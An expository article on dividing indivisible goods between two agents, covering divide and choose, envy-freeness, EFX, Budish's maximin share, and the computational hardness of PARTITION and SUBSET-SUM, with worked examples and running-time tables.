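# Dividing indivisible goods between two agents: EFX, the maximin share, and the cost of computing a fair cut

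## Divide and choose, and what changes when goods cannot be split

Fair division is the study, in mathematics and economics, of how to share things among people who value them differently, such as heirs dividing an estate or divorcing spouses dividing a household. For two people, or agents as the literature calls them, a very old method is divide and choose, also known as cut and choose. One agent, the cutter, splits everything into two parts. The other, the chooser, takes the part he prefers, and the cutter keeps the other. The method works well for land, money or cake, which the cutter can split wherever she likes, but less well for a piano and a car. Economists and computer scientists have studied how much of its fairness remains when the goods must stay whole, and how much computation it takes to find a fair cut.

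### An even cut leaves no envy

The usual origin story for divide and choose is *Genesis 13*, in which the herdsmen of Abram (later Abraham) quarrel with those of his kinsman Lot because the land cannot support both households. Abram proposes that they separate, and offers to go right if Lot goes left, or left if Lot goes right. Lot chooses the well-watered plain of the Jordan. Plaut and Roughgarden (2017), in *Almost Envy-Freeness with General Valuations*, explain why the procedure is fair by having Abraham divide the land into two pieces that he values equally. The biblical passage describes only a free choice between two directions, not a division into equal pieces. Hesiod's *Theogony* is closer to the procedure, because Prometheus sets out two piles of meat and Zeus picks one. Alan Taylor cites both stories in the introduction to Barbanel's *The Geometry of Efficient Fair Division*.

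Mathematicians took up the subject in the early 1940s, when Hugo Steinhaus in Poland asked how to extend divide and choose to three people. His colleagues Stefan Banach and Bronisław Knaster then devised a scheme for any number of people. In Steinhaus's 1948 model, as Hsu (2025) describes it in *Fair Division of Indivisible Items*, the resource is a cake represented by the interval from 0 to 1, which a knife can cut at any point.

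On such a cake, divide and choose leaves neither agent envying the other. Let $v$ be the cutter's value for each piece, and let her slide a knife from the left end to the right. The value on the left of the knife starts at zero and ends at the value of the whole cake. If no single point of the cake has any value, the left side gains and the right side loses without jumps, so at some position the two sides are worth the same to her. She cuts there, into pieces $A$ and $B$ with $v(A) = v(B)$. Whichever piece the chooser takes, she keeps one she values equally, so she does not envy him. He takes a piece he likes at least as well as the other, so he does not envy her.

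Each agent can secure the result by their own move, without knowing the other's tastes or trusting the other. The only demanding step is the even cut, which requires an assumption about the cake. Taylor gives the usual form of this assumption, that any piece worth something contains a smaller piece worth less but still more than nothing. A piano, unlike a slice of cake, does not meet this condition.

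### One house, two heirs

Suppose an estate consists of a single house that both heirs want. Whichever heir gets it, the other gets nothing and is envious. No procedure can prevent this, because no envy-free outcome exists.

Even with several indivisible goods, an envy-free division is not guaranteed to exist. Suppose three goods are worth 5, 3 and 1 to both agents. The total is 9, so two bundles with whole-number values cannot be equal, and since the agents agree about which bundle is better, whoever gets the worse one envies the other. Envy can also be unavoidable when the total is even. If the values are 6, 1 and 1, the agent without the first good gets at most 2 out of 8. An envy-free division can exist when the agents' tastes differ enough, as when one heir wants the house and the other would rather have the car.

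In practice people look for ways round this, such as selling the house and splitting the money, or sharing the car, with one person driving it on weekdays and the other at weekends. Goldberg, Høgh and Hollender (2023), in *The Frontier of Intractability for EFX with Two Agents*, note that sharing a car is hardly an option for people on bad terms, as divorcing couples often are. Hsu's examples of indivisible goods include cinema tickets and pieces of Halloween candy. The standard model therefore excludes these workarounds, so every good goes to one agent and no money changes hands.

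### Goods, bundles and valuations

Two agents divide a set $M$ of $m$ indivisible goods. A bundle is any subset of $M$, including the empty set. Agent $i$ has a valuation $v_i$, which assigns a nonnegative number to every bundle and 0 to the empty bundle. Valuations are monotone, meaning that $v_i(S) \le v_i(T)$ whenever $S \subseteq T$, so adding a good never lowers a bundle's value. An allocation gives each good to exactly one agent, with agent 1 receiving bundle $A_1$ and agent 2 receiving bundle $A_2$.

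The difficulty of fair division depends heavily on what else one assumes about the valuations. The simplest assumption is that they are additive, meaning that a bundle is worth the sum of its goods. If an agent values a piano at 6 and a painting at 5, the two together are worth 11 to that agent. Most research on computing fair divisions assumes additivity, which is reasonable when having one good barely affects the value of another.

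It is less reasonable for two cars. Someone who would pay 6 for the first car alone, or 5 for the second alone, might value the pair at only 10, since one person can drive only one car at a time. Valuations with such diminishing returns are submodular. Formally, whenever $S$ lies inside $T$ and $x$ is a good outside $T$,

$$v(S \cup \{x\}) - v(S) \ge v(T \cup \{x\}) - v(T).$$

In the example, the first car adds 6 to an empty bundle but only 5 to a bundle that already contains the second car. Every additive valuation is also submodular, because each good adds the same value to every bundle that doesn't already contain it.

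Other goods are worth more together than apart. A camera and the only lens that fits it might be worth 5 each but 20 as a pair. The lens adds 5 to an empty bundle but 15 to one containing the camera, so the valuation is not submodular, though it is still monotone. Calling a valuation general monotone means only that the empty bundle is worth nothing and that extra goods never reduce a bundle's value. Such a valuation can cover both goods like the cars and goods like the camera and lens.

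Two standards of fairness come from the theory of cake. Steinhaus, Banach and Knaster aimed at proportionality, which for two agents means that each gets at least half of the total by his or her own lights: $v_i(A_i) \ge \tfrac{1}{2} v_i(M)$. In the late 1950s the physicist George Gamow and the mathematician Marvin Stern pointed out that divide and choose achieves something else as well, because each person ends up with a piece that he or she considers at least tied for the most valuable. That property is envy-freeness. For two agents it consists of two inequalities,

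$$v_1(A_1) \ge v_1(A_2) \quad \text{and} \quad v_2(A_2) \ge v_2(A_1).$$

For two agents with additive valuations, proportionality and envy-freeness are equivalent. An agent's values for the two bundles sum to their value for all the goods, so a bundle is worth at least half the total to them exactly when it is worth at least as much as the other bundle.

When values are not additive, neither envy-freeness nor proportionality guarantees the other. An agent who receives the second car gets 5 out of a possible 10, which is proportional, but she envies the holder of the first car, which she values at 6. If two agents with the values above split the camera and the lens, neither envies the other, but each gets 5 out of 20, which is less than a proportional share. Goldberg and colleagues note that envy-freeness does imply proportionality as long as two bundles are never worth more together than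 the sum of their separate values. All submodular valuations meet this condition, but the valuation of the camera and lens does not. Envy-freeness is thus the more natural starting point for general valuations, though an envy-free division can still be quite wasteful.

### What it costs to find a cut

Taylor distinguishes two aims in fair division, which he calls process and product. The first is to find a step-by-step procedure that leads to a good allocation, and the second is to prove, by any available means, that a good allocation exists. For two people dividing a cake, the sliding knife achieves both. With indivisible goods, however, an agent may be certain that a suitable cut exists and still have no practical way to find it.

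The obvious method is to try every allocation. Each good can go to either of two agents, so there are $2^m$ allocations of $m$ goods. A cutter who does not care which bundle is which can skip half of them, but the number left still doubles with each added good. The table compares the running time of this method with that of one that needs $m^3$ steps, on a machine that performs a billion steps a second.

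| Goods ($m$) | $m^3$ steps | $2^m$ steps | Time for $2^m$ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8,000 | 1,048,576 | about a millisecond |
| 40 | 64,000 | about 1.1 trillion | about 18 minutes |
| 60 | 216,000 | about 1.15 billion billion | about 37 years |

The $m^3$ method finishes in under a millisecond in every row. Its running time is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The exhaustive search takes exponential time. Each additional good doubles its running time, so a computer a thousand times faster could handle only ten more goods in the same time. The input's length is the space needed to write the problem down, so it depends on the number of digits in the values as well as the number of goods. A value of 1,000,000 adds only seven digits, but a method whose running time grows with the values themselves can be slow even when there are few goods.

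The usual evidence that a problem is hard is a comparison with other problems, since a slow method doesn't rule out a faster one. The class NP contains the problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. One example is 3-SAT, the problem of setting $n$ true-or-false variables so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition involves at most three variables. Checking a given setting takes one pass through the list, while finding one that works may mean trying $2^n$ settings. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield polynomial-time methods for every problem in NP. Whether any such method exists is the open question of P versus NP. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence that none exists at 96 percent.

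An NP-hard problem therefore has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P equals NP. This is a weaker claim than saying that it needs exponential time. For 3-SAT, the stronger claim was called the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), and many results in the theory of computing relied on it until October 2026. Then Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than $2^{cn}$ for every constant $c > 0$. This makes no practical difference to someone dividing an estate. OpenAI reached a similar result at the same time, and Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, worked out that OpenAI's algorithm remains an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits in a computer.

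All of this assumes that someone has written the valuations down, which can itself be most of the work. An additive valuation takes $m$ numbers, one for each good, because a bundle's value is the sum of the values of its goods. A general valuation may need a separate number for every non-empty bundle, which makes $2^m - 1$ numbers, or 1,048,575 for 20 goods. To see why, let each non-empty bundle be worth the number of goods in it plus a fraction between 0 and 1, chosen freely for that bundle. Adding a good raises the whole-number part by one, which outweighs any change in the fraction, so the valuation is monotone whatever the fractions are. Knowing all the values but one therefore leaves the last fraction undetermined. Submodular valuations can need just as many numbers, because the same construction works if the whole-number part is replaced by a quantity with steadily diminishing returns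 and the fractions are small enough to preserve them.

Nobody could fill in such a list, so researchers also use a second measure of difficulty. A value query asks an agent "what is this bundle worth to you?", and the query complexity of a problem is the number of such queries a method must make in the worst case. It ignores the computation between queries. For additive valuations it is uninformative, as Goldberg and colleagues remark, because $m$ queries reveal everything and the remaining computation does not count. For more general valuations, it can overstate the difficulty. A proof that a task takes exponentially many queries shows that the information is slow to gather, but a fast method may still exist when the valuation comes in a compact form, such as a few lines of code that an algorithm can inspect.

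### The cutter's problem

When the goods are indivisible, the chooser's step in divide and choose still works. He compares the two bundles, which takes two value queries, and picks the one he prefers, so he does not envy the cutter. Only the cutter's step becomes difficult, and the difficulty depends only on her own valuation. She needs a cut that leaves her satisfied with either bundle, as if the other agent valued the goods exactly as she does.

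With a cake, the cutter can aim for exactly half. With indivisible goods, an exact half may not exist, so she needs another standard for a fair cut. She could make the less valuable bundle as valuable as possible, which is the idea behind the maximin share, introduced in 2011. Or she could accept envy only if removing any single good from the other bundle would eliminate it, which is the EFX criterion, introduced in 2016. Her choice affects both how hard the cut is to find and what she is guaranteed to receive.

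## The maximin share, 2011: Budish's definition and what it guarantees two agents

The idea of making the less valuable bundle as valuable as possible comes from research on university timetables. In *The Combinatorial Assignment Problem*, the economist Eric Budish (2011) asked how a university should allocate seats in popular courses when each student needs several courses, seats cannot be split, and students are not allowed to buy places with money. Budish proposed the maximin share as a standard of fairness for this problem, but it applies equally well to two heirs dividing a house and a car.

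### Course seats, diamonds and rocks

Suppose a university wants its allocation to be Pareto efficient, meaning that no other allocation would make one student better off and none worse off, and wants no student to gain by misreporting his preferences. Budish explained in a 2008 draft of the article that, according to earlier theorems, the only rules that achieve both under some further technical conditions are dictatorships. In a dictatorship, one student picks an entire timetable, the next picks from the seats that remain, and so on.

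Budish used an example with two agents and four goods to show what is wrong with dictatorships. Each agent can take at most two goods, and each agent's values for the four goods add up to 100.

| | Big diamond | Small diamond | Pretty rock | Ugly rock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 70 | 25 | 3 | 2 |
| Second agent | 52 | 40 | 5 | 3 |

Whoever picks first takes both diamonds. The other gets the two rocks, which are worth 5 to the first agent and 8 to the second. Tossing a coin for the first pick gives both agents the same chance beforehand, but one of them still ends up with both diamonds.

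A proportional share is not a workable alternative because students can't take half a seat in every course, so Budish used a thought experiment based on divide and choose. An agent divides the goods into as many bundles as there are agents, and everyone else picks before him. His maximin share is the best he can secure if the others always leave him the bundle he likes least.

In the example, the first agent can pair the goods in three ways. If he puts the diamonds together, the worse bundle is worth 5 to him. If he puts the big diamond with the pretty rock, the worse bundle is worth 27, and if he puts it with the ugly rock, 28. He therefore chooses the last cut, and his maximin share is the small diamond with the pretty rock. The second agent would cut the goods the same way, and his worse bundle would be worth 45. Budish's criterion requires that every agent get a bundle he likes at least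 as much as his maximin share. Dictatorships fail it here because they leave one agent with the two rocks, which either agent values far less than his share.

This definition requires only a ranking of bundles. Any values that rank the bundles in the same order give the same cut and the same share, which is a bundle rather than an amount. That suited Budish's problem, because his students may regard courses as substitutes or complements, and his procedure for allocating seats uses only their rankings of timetables.

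Budish offered a second interpretation of the maximin share, borrowing the phrase "thin veil of ignorance" from the economist Hervé Moulin. An agent behind this veil knows the goods and his own tastes but not the tastes of the others, and the share is what he can insist on from that position. Hsu relates the idea to the philosopher John Rawls's argument that people should choose principles of justice without knowing their place in society.

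Theodore Hill studied the maximin share before Budish, in 1987, and proved a lower bound on it that depends on the value of the largest single good. In *Approximation Algorithms for Computing Maximin Share Allocations*, Amanatidis, Markakis and colleagues (2015) trace Budish's definition to concepts Moulin published in 1990. They credit the version with numerical values, now the usual one, to Bouveret and Lemaître.

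### Why the market falls one student short

To try to give every student this share, Budish uses a market with artificial money, which is worthless outside the allocation. Each student gets a budget, and a computer searches for course prices at which the students' favourite affordable timetables fit the available seats.

If all budgets were equal and the prices balanced supply and demand exactly, every student would get at least her maximin share. Suppose there are $N$ students, each with budget $b$, and one of them gets a timetable she likes less than every bundle in her own best $N$-way split. She could not afford any of those bundles, or she would have bought one, so together they cost more than $Nb$. The bundles contain no more than the seats on offer, so the seats must also cost more than $Nb$ in total. But every course with a positive price is full, so the seats cost exactly what the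 students spent, which is at most $Nb$, a contradiction.

Such prices may not exist. In the example with the diamonds, if two agents have equal budgets, either both can afford the big diamond and both try to buy it, or neither can and it goes unsold. Budish solved this by making the budgets slightly unequal and tolerating a small mismatch between supply and demand. He calculated that for a semester at Harvard Business School, with about 4,500 seats, the mismatch would be at most 11 seats in a single class.

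With these adjustments, the seats together may cost slightly more than $N$ times the smallest budget, so the argument above no longer works for $N$ bundles, but it does for $N+1$. If the budgets are close enough, even the smallest covers at least $1/(N+1)$ of the seats' total cost, so a student who splits the seats into $N+1$ bundles can afford at least one. Budish therefore guarantees each student the share she would have if there were one more student.

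One extra student matters little among hundreds but can matter a great deal between two. If two agents divide two diamonds, each has a maximin share of one diamond. Splitting the diamonds into three bundles would leave one empty, so the share for three is zero. Budish proved a somewhat stronger guarantee for certain cases, which ensures that each agent in his example gets a diamond. The agent with the small diamond may still get the ugly rock with it, which for the first agent means 27 instead of 28. The market also satisfies a second criterion from Budish's 2011 paper, now usually called EF1, under which any envy disappears if one well-chosen good is removed from the envied bundle. *Course Match* (Budish, Cachon and colleagues, 2017) later described a large-scale implementation of the procedure.

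### Two agents with additive values

Two agents don't need a market, because divide and choose gives them their full shares when values are additive. In numerical form, agent $i$'s maximin share for two agents is

$$\mu_i = \max_{S \subseteq M} \; \min\{v_i(S),\, v_i(M \setminus S)\}.$$

The formula gives the value of the worse bundle when $M$ is cut into $S$ and the rest so as to make that value as high as possible. Such a cut is a maximin partition. For three goods worth 5, 3 and 1, the maximin partition separates the first good from the other two, and the share is 4. For goods worth 6, 1 and 1, the partition is the same, but the share is only 2. For a single house, one bundle must be empty, so the share is 0, and an heir who gets nothing has still received her maximin share. Budish acknowledged that the criterion is somewhat pessimistic in this respect. He relied on a separate requirement,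 that the procedure treat identical agents identically, to give both agents a fair chance at the one valuable good.

With additive values, the share is never more than half the total, because two bundles that are both worth more than half would add up to more than everything. Nor can it be far below half unless one good dominates. Suppose an agent goes through the goods in any order and puts each one into whichever bundle is currently worth less. The gap between the bundles never grows larger than the value of the most valuable good, $v_{\max}$, so the worse bundle ends up worth at least half of what remains after subtracting it:

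$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(v_i(M) - v_{\max}\bigr) \;\le\; \mu_i \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2} v_i(M).$$

An agent dividing a hundred books of similar value is therefore guaranteed almost half of their total value, while an agent dividing a house and some crockery may be guaranteed little more than the crockery.

The proof that both agents can get their shares is short. Agent 1 cuts the goods into a maximin partition $(A, B)$ according to her own values. Both bundles are worth at least $\mu_1$ to her, so whichever one is left, she has her share. Agent 2 then takes the bundle he prefers. Because his values are additive, $v_2(A) + v_2(B) = v_2(M)$, so the better bundle is worth at least half the total to him. His share is at most half the total, which gives

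$$\max\{v_2(A),\, v_2(B)\} \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2} v_2(M) \;\ge\; \mu_2.$$

The chooser always gets a proportional share, but the cutter may get less than half because she is guaranteed only $\mu_1$. The chooser doesn't need to know his own maximin share, whereas the cutter must find a maximin partition, a problem that *Approximation Algorithms for Maximin Fair Division* (Barman and Krishnamurthy, 2017) describes as NP-hard even for two agents with additive values.

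For two agents, no guarantee higher than the maximin share can always be met for both, as long as an agent's guarantee depends only on her own valuation and the number of agents. Suppose an agent with valuation $v_1$ were guaranteed more than $\mu_1$, and the other agent had the same valuation. Every cut has a bundle worth at most $\mu_1$ to both of them, so whoever got that bundle would receive less than she was guaranteed. In *Fair Shares*, Babaioff and Feige (2022) make the same point for any number of agents. In any setting where everyone can always get the maximin share, it is at least as high as any other such guarantee that everyone can always get. With three or more agents, however, some sets of additive valuations make it impossible to give everyone the maximin share.

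### When values do not add up

The cutter's half of the proof works for any valuation, since it relies only on the definition of her share. Additivity is necessary for the chooser's half, which depends on two facts: the better of two bundles is worth at least half the total, and the share is at most half the total. Both can fail at once. Consider four goods arranged in a square:

| | Left column | Right column |
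|---|---|---|
| **Top row** | $a$ | $b$ |
| **Bottom row** | $c$ | $d$ |

Agent 1 values a bundle at 1 if it contains a complete column, $\{a,c\}$ or $\{b,d\}$, and at 0 otherwise. Agent 2 follows the same rule for rows, $\{a,b\}$ and $\{c,d\}$. Both valuations are monotone. Agent 1 can cut the square into two columns and agent 2 can cut it into two rows, so each can make two bundles that they value at 1. Neither agent values any bundle at more than 1, so both maximin shares are exactly 1.

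No allocation gives both agents a value of 1. If agent 1 has a complete column, she holds a good from each row, so agent 2 can't complete a row. If she cuts the square into columns, agent 2 values each column at 0, even though he values all four goods together at 1.

The resulting allocation is nevertheless envy-free. Agent 1 has what she wants, and agent 2's column is worthless to him, but the other column is worth no more to him. Babaioff and Feige note that when values are not additive, an envy-free allocation need not give every agent the maximin share, and in this example agent 2 gets none of his.

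Since someone always gets 0 in the square, no positive fraction of the maximin share can be guaranteed to two agents with general monotone valuations. Larger fractions can be guaranteed for narrower classes, such as subadditive valuations, where two bundles together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values. All submodular valuations are subadditive. The table gives the largest fraction of their maximin shares that both agents can always get. Christodoulou, Christoforidis and colleagues (2025) report the submodular and subadditive figures in *Maximin Share Guarantees for Few Agents with Subadditive Valuations*.

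| Valuations of the two agents | Fraction of the share that both can always get |
|---|---|
| Additive | 1 |
| Submodular | 2/3 |
| Subadditive | 1/2 |
| General monotone | 0 |

For subadditive valuations, ordinary divide and choose guarantees each agent at least half of their maximin share. The cutter makes a maximin partition and keeps at least her full share, as before. For the chooser, subadditivity gives $v_2(A) + v_2(B) \ge v_2(M)$, so the better bundle is still worth at least half the total. His share may now be more than half the total. For example, if the goods are two equally good umbrellas and he needs only one, his share is one umbrella, which is worth as much to him as both. But his share can't exceed the value of all the goods, so the better bundle is worth at least half his share.

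A small change to the square shows that two agents with subadditive valuations cannot always both get more than half their maximin share. Suppose both agents now value at ½ every non-empty bundle they previously valued at 0, and their other values stay the same. These valuations are subadditive because the values of any two non-empty bundles sum to at least 1. Both shares are still 1, and one agent still cannot have a column while the other has a row, so at least one of them gets no more than ½. Christodoulou and colleagues use a general version of this construction that works for any number of agents.

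Submodular valuations rule out such abrupt jumps in value, and researchers had already shown that the best possible guarantee for two agents is two thirds of the maximin share. An example from *Existence and Computation of Maximin Fair Allocations Under Matroid-Rank Valuations* (2020) shows why the fraction can't be higher. There are two large goods, $p$ and $q$, worth 2 each, and two small ones, $r$ and $s$, worth 1 each. Agent 1 counts only the more valuable good she receives from each of the pairs $\{p,r\}$ and $\{q,s\}$. Agent 2 does the same with the pairs $\{p,s\}$ and $\{q,r\}$.

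Agent 1 can cut the goods into $\{p,s\}$ and $\{q,r\}$, each worth 3 to her, and agent 2 can cut them into $\{p,r\}$ and $\{q,s\}$, each worth 3 to him. No cut does better, so both shares are 3. An agent with fewer than two goods gets at most 2, so both agents can reach their shares only if each receives exactly two goods. If one agent gets both large goods, the other gets both small ones, worth 2. If each gets one large good and one small one, the allocation matches one agent's cut, and the other agent gets two goods that he or she regards as substitutes, again worth 2. Someone therefore always gets at most two thirds of his or her share.

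Divide and choose does not always give both agents two thirds of their maximin shares, even when valuations are submodular. Suppose two people divide two cars and two pianos. The chooser values one car at 1 and one piano at 1, but a second of either adds nothing. His maximin share is 2, because he could put a car and a piano in each bundle. The cutter values all four goods equally and additively, so she can equally well put the cars in one bundle and the pianos in the other. Either bundle is then worth only 1 to the chooser, half of his share. Giving each person a car and a piano would give both their full shares, but a cutter who considers only her own valuation has no reason to prefer that cut.

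### Envy can remain

Babaioff and Feige distinguish two broad approaches to fairness, one that tries to eliminate or reduce envy between agents and one that tries to give each agent the value she deserves. The maximin share belongs to the second. Hsu points out that it is a threshold, like proportionality. An agent has received her maximin share if her bundle is worth at least as much to her as the worse half of her own hypothetical cut, regardless of what the other agent received.

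In Budish's example of diamonds and rocks, dropping the limit of two goods per agent lets the first agent put the big diamond in one bundle and everything else in the other, which raises his maximin share to 30. If he makes this cut, the second agent takes the big diamond, which she values at 52 against 48 for the rest. The first agent then receives his full maximin share, but he values his goods at 30 and the big diamond at 70.

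In that case the envy is unavoidable, since neither agent can be content without the big diamond. The maximin share also permits envy that the agents could easily avoid. Suppose one heir values the house at 10 and the car at 4, and the other values the house at 4 and the car at 10. Both have a maximin share of 4, so giving the car to the first heir and the house to the second satisfies the criterion, although each envies the other and both would gain by swapping. Divide and choose would not produce this allocation, because the chooser would take the good he prefers and leave the cutter with the one she prefers.

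## The cost of the maximin partition: an old problem about splitting numbers evenly

Divide and choose gives two agents with additive values their full maximin shares if the cutter finds a maximin partition. Learning her own values is easy, but computing the partition is much harder than the chooser's task. With 100 goods, he compares the total values of the two bundles, which takes fewer than 100 additions. She has $2^{99}$ different cuts to consider, and unless a cut is exactly even, she can't tell by looking at it whether a better one exists.

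### Half the total

The core of the cutter's task is PARTITION, the problem of deciding whether a list of positive whole numbers can be split into two groups with the same sum. PARTITION is one of the 21 problems that Richard Karp proved NP-complete in 1972, meaning that they are NP-hard and belong to NP.

To turn a list of numbers into a fair division problem, let each number be the cutter's value for one good, and let $V$ be the total. Her maximin share is at most $V/2$, and it equals $V/2$ exactly when some cut gives both bundles the same value. A fast way to compute her share would therefore solve PARTITION quickly, since we could check whether the share is $V/2$. Finding a maximin partition is at least as hard as computing the share, because the share is the value of the partition's less valuable bundle.

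The hardness of PARTITION comes from a closely related problem, SUBSET-SUM, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target $t$. *A Note on the NP-Hardness of PARTITION Via First-Order Projections* (2025) describes the usual translation, which adds two numbers to the list. If the original numbers sum to $S$, the new ones can be $2S - t$ and $S + t$. For the list 3, 5, 6 with target 8, $S$ is 14, so the new numbers are 20 and 22, and the total is 56. Each side of an even split gets 28, so 20 and 22 must go on opposite sides. The side with 20 then needs 8 more from the original list, which 3 and 5 provide.

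SUBSET-SUM is in turn hard because 3-SAT can be reduced to it. The standard proof encodes the true-or-false variables and their conditions in the digits of very long numbers. Each variable gets two numbers, one for "true" and one for "false". Both have a 1 in a column reserved for that variable, and each also has a 1 in the column of every condition its setting satisfies. The target has a 1 in each variable's column, so exactly one of the variable's two numbers must be chosen. In each condition's column the target has a 3, and two filler numbers can supply at most 2 of it, so at least one chosen setting must satisfy the condition. No column adds up to more than 5, so nothing carries into the next.

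With 50 variables and 200 conditions, this construction produces 500 numbers, most of them very long, and a target of 250 digits. The proof shows that no fast method works for every list of numbers unless P equals NP, but it relies on numbers far longer than anyone would use to value the goods in an estate.

### Listing the sums that can occur

When the values are small whole numbers, the cutter can keep track of sums instead of checking every bundle. Forty goods worth at most 10 each form about 1.1 trillion bundles, but those bundles have at most 401 different values. Bundles with the same value are interchangeable for her purpose, so she needs to remember only one for each value.

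A dynamic programme uses this fact, building the answer to a large problem from stored answers to smaller ones. It starts with the sum 0, for the empty bundle, and takes the goods one at a time. For each good, it keeps every sum found so far and also stores each of those sums plus the good's value. It can drop any sum above half the total, because the other bundle is then worth less and its sum is also on the list.

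Suppose the cutter values five goods at 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4. The total is 30, so she looks for sums up to 15.

| Good added | Sums she can reach, up to 15 |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| 8 | 0, 8 |
| 7 | 0, 7, 8, 15 |
| 6 | 0, 6, 7, 8, 13, 14, 15 |
| 5 | 0, 5, 6, 7, 8, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15 |
| 4 | 0 and every number from 4 to 15 |

Her share is the largest number in the last row, 15. In this case she could have stopped after the second good, since no cut can do better than an even one. To recover the bundle itself, she notes beside each sum which good first produced it. The sum 15 first appeared when she added 7 to 8, and 8 appeared when she added 8 to nothing, so one bundle holds the goods worth 8 and 7 and the other holds the rest. (Giving each good in turn to the poorer bundle, starting with the most valuable, would have ended at 17 against 13.)

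For each of the $m$ goods, the programme goes through a list of at most $V/2 + 1$ sums, so it takes about $mV/2$ steps. If an heir spreads 1,000 points over 50 goods, it takes about 25,000 steps, or a fraction of a millisecond. With 100 goods and values of up to six digits, the total stays below 100 million, so the programme needs at most 5 billion steps, or about five seconds at a billion steps a second. If the values have twelve digits instead, the input is twice as long but the running time grows a millionfold, to about 58 days.

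This running time is called pseudo-polynomial because it is polynomial in the number of goods and the size of the values, but exponential in the number of digits needed to write the values. An NP-hard problem that has a pseudo-polynomial algorithm is weakly NP-hard. It is hard only when the numbers are very large, whereas a strongly NP-hard problem stays hard even when all its numbers are small.

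Researchers have made the method much faster since Richard Bellman's 1957 version. *Subset Sum in Almost-Linear Time* (Jin and Mao, 2026) lists a series of improvements and presents a new algorithm that solves SUBSET-SUM in $O(n + \Delta^{1+o(1)})$ time, where $n$ is the number of integers and $\Delta$ is the largest of them. Apart from the time needed to read the input, the running time is now almost proportional to the largest single value, rather than to the number of goods times the total. Chen, Mao and Zhang independently reached the same bound in the same month. It is still unknown whether the small extra factor can be removed, and Jin and Mao suggest starting with PARTITION.

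### Meeting in the middle

If the values have many digits but there are few goods, the cutter can use a method that Ellis Horowitz and Sartaj Sahni published in 1974. She divides the goods into two groups of equal size, for the computation only, and lists the value of every bundle within each group. She sorts the second list. For each value $s$ in the first list, she looks up the largest value in the second that does not exceed $V/2 - s$. The pair with the largest total gives her a maximin partition.

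With the five goods above, let the first group be 8 and 7, with sums 0, 7, 8 and 15. The second group is 6, 5 and 4, with sums 0, 4, 5, 6, 9, 10, 11 and 15. The best partner for both 8 and 7 is 6, which gives 14 and 13 respectively. The sums 0 and 15 pair to give 15. She has written down 12 sums instead of 32.

The saving grows quickly with the number of goods, because each list has only $2^{m/2}$ entries and looking up an entry in a sorted list takes few steps. Trying all $2^{60}$ allocations of 60 goods would take 37 years at a billion steps a second. The lists for 60 goods have about a billion entries each, so the same computer needs about a minute, whether the values have 5 digits or 20. It must also store a billion sums. In 1981, Schroeppel and Shamir found a way to reduce the memory to about $2^{m/4}$ entries, or about 33,000 for 60 goods, while keeping the same running time.

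For half a century nobody could lower the exponent. In July, *Faster Exact Algorithms for Equal-Subset-Sum* (2026) still described whether an algorithm could run in $2^{(0.5-\delta)n}$ time, for some constant $\delta > 0$, as a long-standing open question. In October, OpenAI released an algorithm that takes $O(2^{0.49n})$ time, and Li and Ye (2026), in *Subset Sum via Partial Match*, independently reduced the exponent from $\tfrac{1}{2}$ to $\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{450000}$ using a different method.

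Both results build on the representation technique. In the 1974 method, every bundle arises in exactly one way, as a left part plus a right part. Li and Ye let the two parts overlap on a third of the goods. In this overlap, the right part can contain a good with a minus sign, which cancels the same good in the left part, so a single bundle can arise in many ways. The algorithm needs to find only one of them, so it can use a random test to discard most of the partial sums and still have a reasonable chance of keeping at least one way of making the right bundle. It must then discard false matches, in which some good appears twice or a minus sign cancels nothing. Li and Ye's speedup comes from a faster way of discarding these matches.

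These algorithms decide whether a subset sums to an exact target, but the cutter wants the most valuable bundle worth no more than half the total. Her problem is a special case of the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable selection of items within a weight limit. Nederlof's survey *An Invitation to "Fine-grained Complexity of NP-Complete Problems"* (2026) cites a reduction from knapsack to SUBSET-SUM that extends such results to knapsack. These results help her little in practice. For 100 goods, lowering the exponent from 50 to 49 halves the main factor in the running time, but Li and Ye's improvement would halve it only with 450,000 goods.

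### Which lists of numbers are hard

A typical list of values can be far easier to split evenly than the worst one. Suppose 40 goods have random whole-number values from 1 to 1,000, and the total happens to be even. If the cutter tosses a coin to assign each good to a bundle, the two bundles usually differ by a few thousand at most. The difference is always an even number, and a normal approximation puts the chance that it is exactly zero at about 1 in 4,600. There are over 100 million even splits, and the cutter can find one by repeating the coin tosses a few thousand times. She can then stop, because no other split can be better.

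If the values are instead random numbers of up to 20 digits, the same number of cuts produces differences spread over a much larger range, and the chance that at least one cut is exactly even is about one in a billion. The cutter must then settle for the least uneven cut. No obvious sign tells her when she has found it, so she must somehow rule out all the others.

The change happens when the number of possible cuts roughly equals the size of the values, so that the values have about as many binary digits as there are goods. For 40 goods, that is about 12 decimal digits. Christian Borgs, Jennifer Chayes and Boris Pittel proved in 2001 that the transition is sharp. As the number of goods grows, random lists with shorter numbers almost always have a split that is even, or off by one if the total is odd, and lists with longer numbers almost never do. The search gets easier the further the numbers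 fall below the threshold. Jin and Mao note that if the numbers are no larger than some fixed power of $n$, the reachable sums of a random list almost always include every whole number in a wide range around half the total.

Household goods are usually on the easy side of the threshold. The value of a 400,000-dollar house takes 19 binary digits to write, while the values in an estate with 50 goods would need about 50 binary digits to reach the threshold. Real values are not random. People round them, and a single house may be worth more than everything else together. Jin and Mao also describe how to build lists of small numbers whose reachable sums have gaps throughout, but the dynamic programme still handles these lists well because their numbers are small.

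Even above the threshold, random lists are easier than the worst case. In 2010, Nick Howgrave-Graham and Antoine Joux introduced the representation technique, which solves random instances of SUBSET-SUM in about $2^{0.337n}$ steps. Others later reduced this to $2^{0.283n}$. For 100 numbers, that is about 330 million steps, compared with roughly $10^{15}$ for meeting in the middle.

### Almost the whole share

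A cutter whose values have many digits can also round them. The dynamic programme then has fewer sums to track, and with suitable rounding she loses at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of her maximin share.

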